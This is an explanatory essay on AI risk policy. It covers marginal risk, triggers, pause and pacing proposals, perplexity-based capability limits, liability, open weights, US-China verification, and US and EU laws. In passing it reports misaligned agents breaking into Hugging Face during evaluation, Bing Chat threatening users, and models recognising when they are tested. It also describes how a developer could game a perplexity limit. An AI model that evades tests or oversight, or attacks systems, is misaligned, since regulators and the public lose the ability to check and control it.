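A government can narrow the question by looking only at marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a deadly biological attack over ten years is 1% without AI and 1.2% with it. Making AI models useless to attackers would remove at most 0.2 percentage points, whereas tighter control of dangerous materials could also reduce the other 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue along these lines in *AI as Normal Technology*, and they think defences against existing bioterrorism will also work against terrorists who use AI.

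People have drawn opposite conclusions about regulation from the idea of marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of earlier technologies such as search engines. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to concentrate on marginal risks and, because the evidence on them is inconclusive, calls for rules that would produce more of it. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should not depart from existing regulation until they understand the marginal risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Casado as part of a broad group that wants strong evidence before governments commit themselves.

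Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. If each new model adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk from the one before, no single release looks worth regulating, but ten releases add a full percentage point. Marginal risk hardly helps in judging loss of control. That risk would not exist without AI, so the marginal risk is the whole risk, and experts dispute how large that is.

### Measures that pay off under many forecasts

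Some measures are worth taking whichever experts are right. If spending $20 billion on detecting outbreaks and protecting hospitals from hackers prevented $25 billion in losses from ordinary disease and cybercrime, a government could approve the spending without deciding how likely an AI catastrophe is.

Narayanan and Kapoor call these "no regret" policies. Their examples include early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers. They also want governments to promote competition, partly through open model releases, but concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course.

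A measure that is worthwhile under every forecast may still be inadequate under the worst one. If the hypothetical 10% estimate were right, a government that took only no-regret measures would pass up a rule worth $80 billion more than it cost. Resilience also depends on people being able to recover, which the most worried experts doubt.

Such measures have not been easy to carry out either, despite broad support. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can sometimes restrict a few companies. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete US federal action even on measures that both sides supported, such as transparency and auditing.

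Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate AI, but not to regulate it heavily yet. Hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers can take years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious may act too late. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on these preparations, and argue that a 5% chance of "some positive impact" would justify the cost a thousand times over.

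That argument leaves out how large the impact would be. If the invented $10 trillion loss has a probability of 1%, a measure with a 5% chance of cutting that risk by a thousandth would be worth only $5 million. Winter and Bullock have much larger stakes in mind, because they assume a real possibility that AI will bring a change as great as the Industrial Revolution within ten years. Governments have good reason to prepare even on more modest assumptions, but nearly unlimited spending makes sense only if they accept Winter and Bullock's.

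### Agreeing in advance on a trigger

People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Suppose a legislature passes the $20 billion rule now, to take effect only if an AI model proves able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. A sceptic who gives that a 1% chance expects the rule to cost $200 million. Someone who gives it an 80% chance can expect the rule to be in force when it is needed. Bommasani, Narayanan and 18 other researchers recommended this approach in *Science* in July 2025, and noted that governments already use it in fiscal policy and disaster planning.

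Several AI companies have published their own triggers. Anthropic promised stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Bommasani and colleagues report that it applied such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without waiting for proof that the model needed them. In this case, the trigger worked much like a precautionary principle.

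A trigger depends on a reliable test, and some models can now recognise when they are being tested. Deciding whether a model has met the condition can also be difficult, as METR and Anthropic found with the threshold for AI-accelerated research. A company can rewrite its own threshold more easily than it can change a law. The warning also has to come early enough to be useful. Winter and Bullock's point about preparation applies here too, because a rule that takes effect overnight achieves little if nobody has trained the inspectors.

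### Rules whose first purpose is to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient limits what companies can sell, while a nutrition label requires them to disclose what their food contains. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone the AI equivalent of a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce the equivalent of a label.

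The cost-benefit formula can be used to estimate what such information is worth. Suppose a government considers it equally likely that the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%. If it adopts the hypothetical $20 billion rule without learning more, its average net gain is $30.5 billion, halfway between losing $19 billion and gaining $80 billion. If it could first learn which probability was right, it would adopt the rule only at 10%, and its average gain would rise to $40 billion. Learning the probability first is worth the difference, $9.5 billion. A reporting requirement that cost $50 million would pay for itself even with a 1% chance of providing the answer, as long as the answer arrived before the catastrophe and the government acted on it.

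Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind. Developers would register their frontier models, publish risk assessments, allow outside assessments and report serious incidents. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of these measures as of February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute. California and New York have since passed transparency laws. Casper and colleagues also defend using a model's cost or the computing power used to train it to decide who must report. Both are poor measures of danger, but a mistake in a reporting rule would probably cause nothing worse than some unnecessary paperwork.

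Companies may not produce this evidence voluntarily. Casper and colleagues quote a legal warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help the other side in court. If the law required companies to document risks, and courts could compare one developer's records with another's, keeping quiet would no longer be safer for them.

One objection is that the information could lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that it would do so only if it persuaded policymakers, which is the point of collecting it. A harder problem is that a reporting rule may miss the incidents that matter. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, LawAI argues that the Act's reporting duty has key limitations, and that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty in light of its purpose. LawAI sees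 the same risk in two other 2026 incidents, one involving RubyGems and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal.

### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

The dispute grew out of California's failed attempt to regulate frontier AI in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, in September and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

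Casper and colleagues worry that such a standard can be used to delay action. They note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also asked for more research while the damage continued. They quote three similar calls for patience without naming the speakers: a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper on climate change and a letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

They also argue that the available evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to reveal. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth. They found that five of *A Path*'s 17 authors had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI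 companies.

These are good reasons to look closely at who is asking for more evidence, but they don't show that the request is wrong. Tobacco companies hid strong evidence of harm, but nobody has shown that AI companies are hiding equally strong evidence of a coming catastrophe.

Newsom had asked three senior academics and policy experts to lead a study of what California should do instead, which produced the *California Report* of June 2025. Bommasani was one of its two lead writers, but the report is closer to Casper and colleagues' position than his earlier article might suggest, because it counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do terrible damage. That example fits AI less well than they imply, because physicists have a reliable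 theory of nuclear explosions, while Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has one for AI catastrophe.

Their history of the internet is a better argument for acting early. The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988, a graduate student released a program meant to count the connected machines, and it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Researchers had known about such weaknesses for years, but the underlying flaws were still there when the internet became a commercial network, and by then they were much harder to fix.

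Bommasani and colleagues recommend more disclosure by developers, independent testing, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm, but they endorse no particular bill. They say they are uncertain whether warnings of the most extreme risks are right, but that if those warnings are right, the cost of inaction now is "extremely high".

The *Science* article of July 2025 recommends many of the same measures. It acknowledges that industries have used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and this time its authors disclosed ties to companies. By then, the two sides largely agreed on the first steps, but not on how strong the evidence must be before a government can ban or license a model. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret the company's campaign to create doubt. Green thought such decisions should rest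 on what is "reasonable in the circumstance". A legislature would get little help from that standard if one adviser put the probability at 0.1% and another at 10%.

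## Why do people who share the worry want different remedies?

Two advisers who both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% may still recommend different laws because they disagree about how the catastrophe would happen or how long it would take to learn to prevent it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing from the Federation of American Scientists, uses AI-assisted cyberattacks as an example. People who think AI is mostly hype consider the concern overrated. Those who see AI as a normal technology expect defensive systems to spread over the next couple of decades and keep the problem manageable. Those who expect superintelligence fear attacks beyond human control in the near future and want a revolutionary approach to regulation. But people in this last group also disagree about what to do, and much of the argument in 2026 was between them.

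| Remedy | How it would work | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or pause | A law forbids superintelligence, or stops work on the most advanced models for a time | Nobody can yet build it safely, and other countries will stop too |
| Agreed limits on capability | Developers stop at a measured level until safeguards catch up | Someone can measure capability, and researchers can use the time gained |
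| Government approval | An agency can block a model it considers too dangerous | Tests reveal the danger before the harm happens |
| Transparency and outside testing | Developers disclose risks and let outsiders inspect their work | People who find a danger can get it fixed |
| Liability | Developers pay for the damage their systems do | Courts can trace the damage, and the developer can afford it |
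| Resilience | Society strengthens its defences and its ability to recover | Defences keep pace, and the damage isn't permanent |
| International agreement | Countries accept the same limits and check each other | Rivals prefer joint restraint to racing, and can detect cheating |

### A ban, a pause or a slower pace

The most direct remedy is not to build superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development. White quotes Casar as saying "This isn't a pause on all AI" in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*.

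One objection to a ban is that legislators would be prohibiting something that nobody has built and that experts define in different ways. They would have to pick a measurable point at which developers must stop, and they might pick one that rules out useful, harmless systems. Supporters can reply that a legislature can raise a limit it has set too low, but it may be impossible to correct the mistake of setting one too high.

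Dario Amodei shares much of the worry but opposes a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, posted on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face breach had shown how a group of misaligned agents might behave. He feared that in 6–12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

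His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

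Amodei thinks the pause that the Future of Life Institute wanted in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The heads of two rival companies backed him the same day. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", as Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right'*. In July, AI company employees had already asked for Washington's help in building a slowdown plan, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that developers could not responsibly continue at full speed for long, because none of them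 could yet align and monitor its models reliably enough. Pachocki wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce mandatory standards, according to Mink, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

The Trump administration was much less receptive. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the prediction of human extinction a hoax. Vice President JD Vance opposed a "one-world governance structure" and said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop, or build a defence against it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained of "alarmism without solutions". When an interviewer pointed out that executives were asking for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

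### Why companies that want to slow down keep racing

Bessent's reply is reasonable if a company can slow down by itself without losing much. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for A, then for B.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

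Each company gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, so both prefer slowing down together. But if B slows down, A can get 4 by racing and taking B's customers. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, an executive can sincerely want a slowdown while running a company that doesn't slow down.

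A government could change the outcome by fining companies that race. A fine worth 2 points would cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and the value of racing together from 1 to −1. Each company would then do better by slowing down, whatever the other did.

The numbers also depend on how dangerous the companies think the race is. If each believed that winning could easily end in disaster, it might value racing alone at only 2, even without a fine. Each would then prefer to slow down if its rival did, but not alone. Proof that the other was keeping its promise would matter more than a penalty. Someone who thinks executives are truly frightened may therefore think inspection is enough, while someone who thinks executives underestimate the danger will want a law with fines.

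Amodei believes that a company can also change its rivals' incentives by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Setting an example may work for a practice that requires little sacrifice, but a company that gave up a year of progress to do so would probably lose its lead and much of its influence.

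### How long would a slowdown have to last?

In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and thinks people can build it safely. He outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

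Under the speed limit, a company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. This would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next, without stopping people from doing research themselves.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, supports the waiting period but thinks it is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's experiment, a 14-day wait, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Delaying a single training run by six weeks while research continued would postpone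 dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These figures are medians from the group's own model, with wide ranges around them.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's leaders proved determined to race no matter what, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Lifland believes people need many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, whereas Amodei thinks even one or two would help a lot.

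The remedy depends largely on how long the research takes. If it takes one year and the United States is two years ahead of China, American companies could slow down together and still be first. If it takes ten years, no plausible lead is long enough, and only an agreement with China could provide the time.

The lead may already be too short even for Amodei's plan, which is to preserve it with export controls on chips while the United States seeks cooperation with China on safety. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their lead is probably longer than that.

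### A limit based on measured capability

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They argued that it is essential both to keep building smarter AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

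They propose evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They think solving alignment would not be enough to make unlimited capability safe, because even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They would relax the limits as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

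A limit needs a measure, and Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word, and researchers record the probability it gave to the one that actually came next:

*log-perplexity = −(average of the logarithms of those probabilities)*

A model that always gave the correct token a 25% probability would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. At 50%, the perplexity would be 2, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss" because developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

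Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki released OpenAI's perplexity figures for 13 models, although this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Log-perplexity has also remained informative as models have become too capable for many ordinary tests.

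Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, such as how to write code or solve scientific problems. A limit on loss would give developers a reason to get more out of that later stage, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train models.

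A limit based only on pretraining loss could miss gains in capability that come from later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Such a limit might even increase the danger, because reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own.

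Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how easily a company could manipulate a model's measured perplexity. A developer could probably build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones.

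They also worry about an "overhang", a store of improvements that a company has discovered but not used. Suppose a limit held for a year while researchers kept finding better training methods. If the company then broke the limit, or a rival stole the methods, capabilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because a temporary delay gives people more time and a crude standard can be improved. They would prefer to restrict research on training methods as well.

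Pachocki had already acknowledged some of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing laboratories. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so other companies would need a shared set of test data. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could create one fairly easily. But Pachocki didn't say who would judge whether a company had reached the limit, where the first limit would be, or what progress in understanding and monitoring AI would justify raising it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay by Altman and Brockman, calls it all "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

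### Approval, inspection and liability

Government approval does not have to depend on a single number, because officials can judge a model on many tests. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for the government to have legal power to block dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. That concern is reasonable, because a large company can more easily afford lawyers and months of testing than a new competitor can. A legislature could reduce the problem by exempting developers of less capable models, but a new company trying to catch up with the frontier would still face those costs.

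Approval before release also comes too late if the danger starts during testing, as it did in the Hugging Face breach. In November, Amodei extended his proposal to training and internal use, with a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but would still rather the government made those judgements than the companies.

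Transparency and outside testing have the widest support, since even people who doubt the danger can agree to look for it. Lifland and Amodei disagree about a pause, but both want evaluators embedded in AI companies, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and he says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. The main weakness is that an evaluator who finds a danger may have no power to stop the work. But a government that wanted to enforce a capability limit would need people inside the company anyway, so inspection is also useful to supporters of stricter remedies.

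Liability lets developers decide how to make their systems safe, but makes them pay if they fail. The Delphi panel held developers highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of the risks it considered, but that doesn't settle whether they should have to pass a test beforehand or pay damages afterwards. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wants companies to be accountable for their agents' attacks. He warned that if everyone could blame the agent, "everyone's agent" would attack everyone else's. Sacks said that existing rules already hold AI companies responsible for harmful tools.

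Legal liability works best for damage that a company can afford. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion risks causing $10 trillion in damage. It can lose at most its own value, so it has a financial reason to care about only a tenth of the harm. If the catastrophe kills everyone, nobody will be left to sue. Governments could require insurance, or impose heavy penalties for near misses so that companies pay for carelessness before it causes a disaster. But an insurer would need some way to set the premium, and experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

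### Resilience and the release of model weights

Resilience appeals most to people who expect some preventive measures to fail and think society can survive the failure. FAS recommends speeding up the use of AI to improve cybersecurity, protect against disease and defend infrastructure, along with backup systems and crisis response plans. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on similar measures. Critics can object that a better hospital network can't reverse a permanent loss of control. Supporters can answer that strong defences make it harder for an AI to take control, since it would have fewer vulnerable computers to hijack.

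OpenAI describes a "defenders window", a limited period when frontier AI can help defenders before similar models become widely available. A slowdown could extend that period, so people who want resilience have a reason to support one even if they doubt that AI will escape human control. But the extra time would help only if hospitals, banks and software companies used it to repair their systems.

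Disagreement over a single belief can lead people who share the worry to opposite remedies, as with the release of model weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can train the model to ignore its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw their copies.

Someone who thinks society can manage misuse may therefore see releasing a model as protection against extreme concentration of power. Universities, small companies and poorer countries could study and adapt it without depending on a few corporations. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued in July that the defining question is who gets to use superintelligence, not whether it arrives, according to SmarterX. But if a single user could cause a mass-casualty attack, release would remove the developer's main means of preventing one. People who are equally afraid of extreme risks may thus disagree about whether to release the model.

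Supporters and opponents of open models may also be right about different dangers. If an open model finds a flaw in widely used software, programmers may be able to fix it within days. If it helps someone design a new virus, developing and distributing a vaccine will take much longer. A developer could therefore release a model with weak biological abilities and withhold a model with strong ones, if tests could distinguish them.

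A developer could also give a new model to defenders first and publish its weights later. People worried about concentrated power would have to accept a temporary monopoly, and those worried about misuse the eventual release of the weights. This compromise fails if the danger is loss of control, because it would never be safe to release a system that nobody could control.

### The United States, China and the problem of checking

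The two-company table also applies to countries, except that no higher government can fine them. In the September debate, the chair of the House committee that handles AI bills called it "extremely naive" to expect China to match American restraint. Bessent said the United States must not lose its lead, and warned that Chinese models may be 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones but lack guardrails. Casar argued for diplomacy instead, because he considers this an arms race that nobody can win.

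People who share the worry disagree partly about what losing an AI race with China would mean. An official who expects the winner to gain a lasting military advantage will see slowing down alone as the worst outcome. An official who expects the winner to lose control of its own AI has much less reason to race, whatever China does. Fear of losing control would make an agreement easier, but only if leaders in both countries shared it.

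Trump said in late September that he did not want an AI safety deal with China, but his administration planned to propose a system for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Amodei has praised White House steps towards a hotline for reporting them. Two governments can share warnings without much trust, because both would want to know about an attack by rogue agents. Agreeing to slow down is riskier, because a country that cheats could pull ahead before the other found out.

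Checking such an agreement would be difficult. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres, but the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. A better training method would be even harder to detect, because researchers could develop it in secret and store it as a few files.

A limit on computing power would be easier to check than one on perplexity, but it could miss powerful models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A treaty that restricted only larger training runs would have allowed these models. If training becomes still more efficient, inspectors will have to look for smaller and less conspicuous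 projects.

Embedded evaluators could examine the code as well as the chips, but neither government seems likely to give the other's inspectors that much access. They might accept a neutral body, or limit inspections to the largest data centres and tolerate some uncertainty about the rest. Whether that is enough again depends on how large a project it would take to cause a disaster. A little cheating might not matter if it would take a huge one, but could defeat the whole agreement if a small one would do.

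### Three international appeals

International proposals in November 2026 mostly did not address these questions. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and leaves unclear who decides when testing is appropriate. The United States and China, two of the most important rivals in the race between countries, did not sign, and neither did Google and Meta, two of the most important in the race between companies.

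On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). His appeal could bring in countries that have no frontier laboratory but would suffer from a catastrophe. However, it doesn't settle which risks the framework should cover or what the overseers could do to a government that refused to cooperate.

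A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026).

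The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives Burnham an advantage over the organisers of the Paris Call. But "human oversight" could mean that a person approves each important action, or only that someone can switch the system off. The outline also sets no limit on capability or speed, so a country could accept all four aims and still race to build superintelligence.

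## Why has it been easier to make law about harm that has already happened?

None of the three November appeals would be legally binding. The binding AI laws that passed most easily deal with harm that has visible victims. In April 2025, the US House of Representatives voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Seven months earlier, Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a California bill to prevent AI catastrophes, although both houses of the legislature had passed it.

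By the end of 2025, nearly every US state had a law against some kind of deepfake, while only California and New York had laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Illinois legislators have since passed a third, SB 315, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These totals exaggerate the difference in how hard the two kinds of law are to pass. Every state has its own criminal code, so each legislature has a reason to ban deepfakes. But one state's frontier law can cover every large developer that offers a model there, which leaves less for other states to do.

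### Who has to do what, and what a violation costs

| Law | Whom it covers | What they must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US, 2025) | Anyone who publishes intimate images of an identifiable person without consent; platforms that host users' posts | Not publish them; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor; civil penalties for platforms |
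| SB 243 (California, 2025) | Companies that run companion chatbots | Tell users who might think otherwise that they are talking to AI; have a plan for suicidal users; remind minors to take a break every three hours | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, undergo yearly audits, withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for later violations |
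| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025, since amended) | Largely the same developers | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
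| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally those above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure models against theft | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Congress found it easy to define what the Take It Down Act forbids, because people had been posting real intimate photographs of former partners for years. The act covers those as well as fakes, so no legislator had to take a position on how dangerous AI is. Digital rights groups still warned that platforms with only 48 hours to act would delete lawful images instead of checking each request, and that the act did not punish false requests. But they objected to how the act would be enforced, and hardly anyone defended the people who make such images.

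California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which maintain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot, testified in favour of the bill. Companies can still offer such chatbots to children if they provide the warnings, break reminders and crisis plans the law requires.

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Newsom agreed in his veto message that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and left out smaller ones that might prove just as dangerous.

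A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks but sets no limit on what they can build or release. The state attorney general can seek a fine if a company breaks its framework, which gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. But a company can choose to promise little, and it can weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons.

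New York's legislature tried to go further with the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

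Both states passed disclosure requirements but not limits on development. Disclosure costs companies less, and a governor can support it without believing that a catastrophe is likely.

Legislatures often punish risky behaviour before it hurts anyone. Driving drunk is an offence even if nobody is hurt, because a test can measure alcohol and decades of crashes have shown how much is dangerous. Legislators can also measure the computation that goes into an AI model, but they have no past catastrophes from which to judge how much is dangerous, and the threshold they choose can go out of date. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, for example, seem to fall below California's threshold for a frontier model.

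The EU AI Act goes further than either state law. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to reduce "systemic" risks as well as describe them. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons among these risks. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, and can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

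The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins of 2026, but legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). This is probably partly because the Act mainly concerns models that a company has put on the market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being evaluated.

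### Three federal proposals with power over development

US federal proposals moved from disclosure towards control in the second half of 2026. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, were drafting the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national ones, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. The Future of Privacy Forum put the maximum penalty at $1 million a day.

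Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July. It would have placed heavier duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could also have issued an emergency order against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer could then have demanded a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The hearing would have had to address the scientific dispute, because the government would have had to show that a catastrophe was imminent before one had ever happened.

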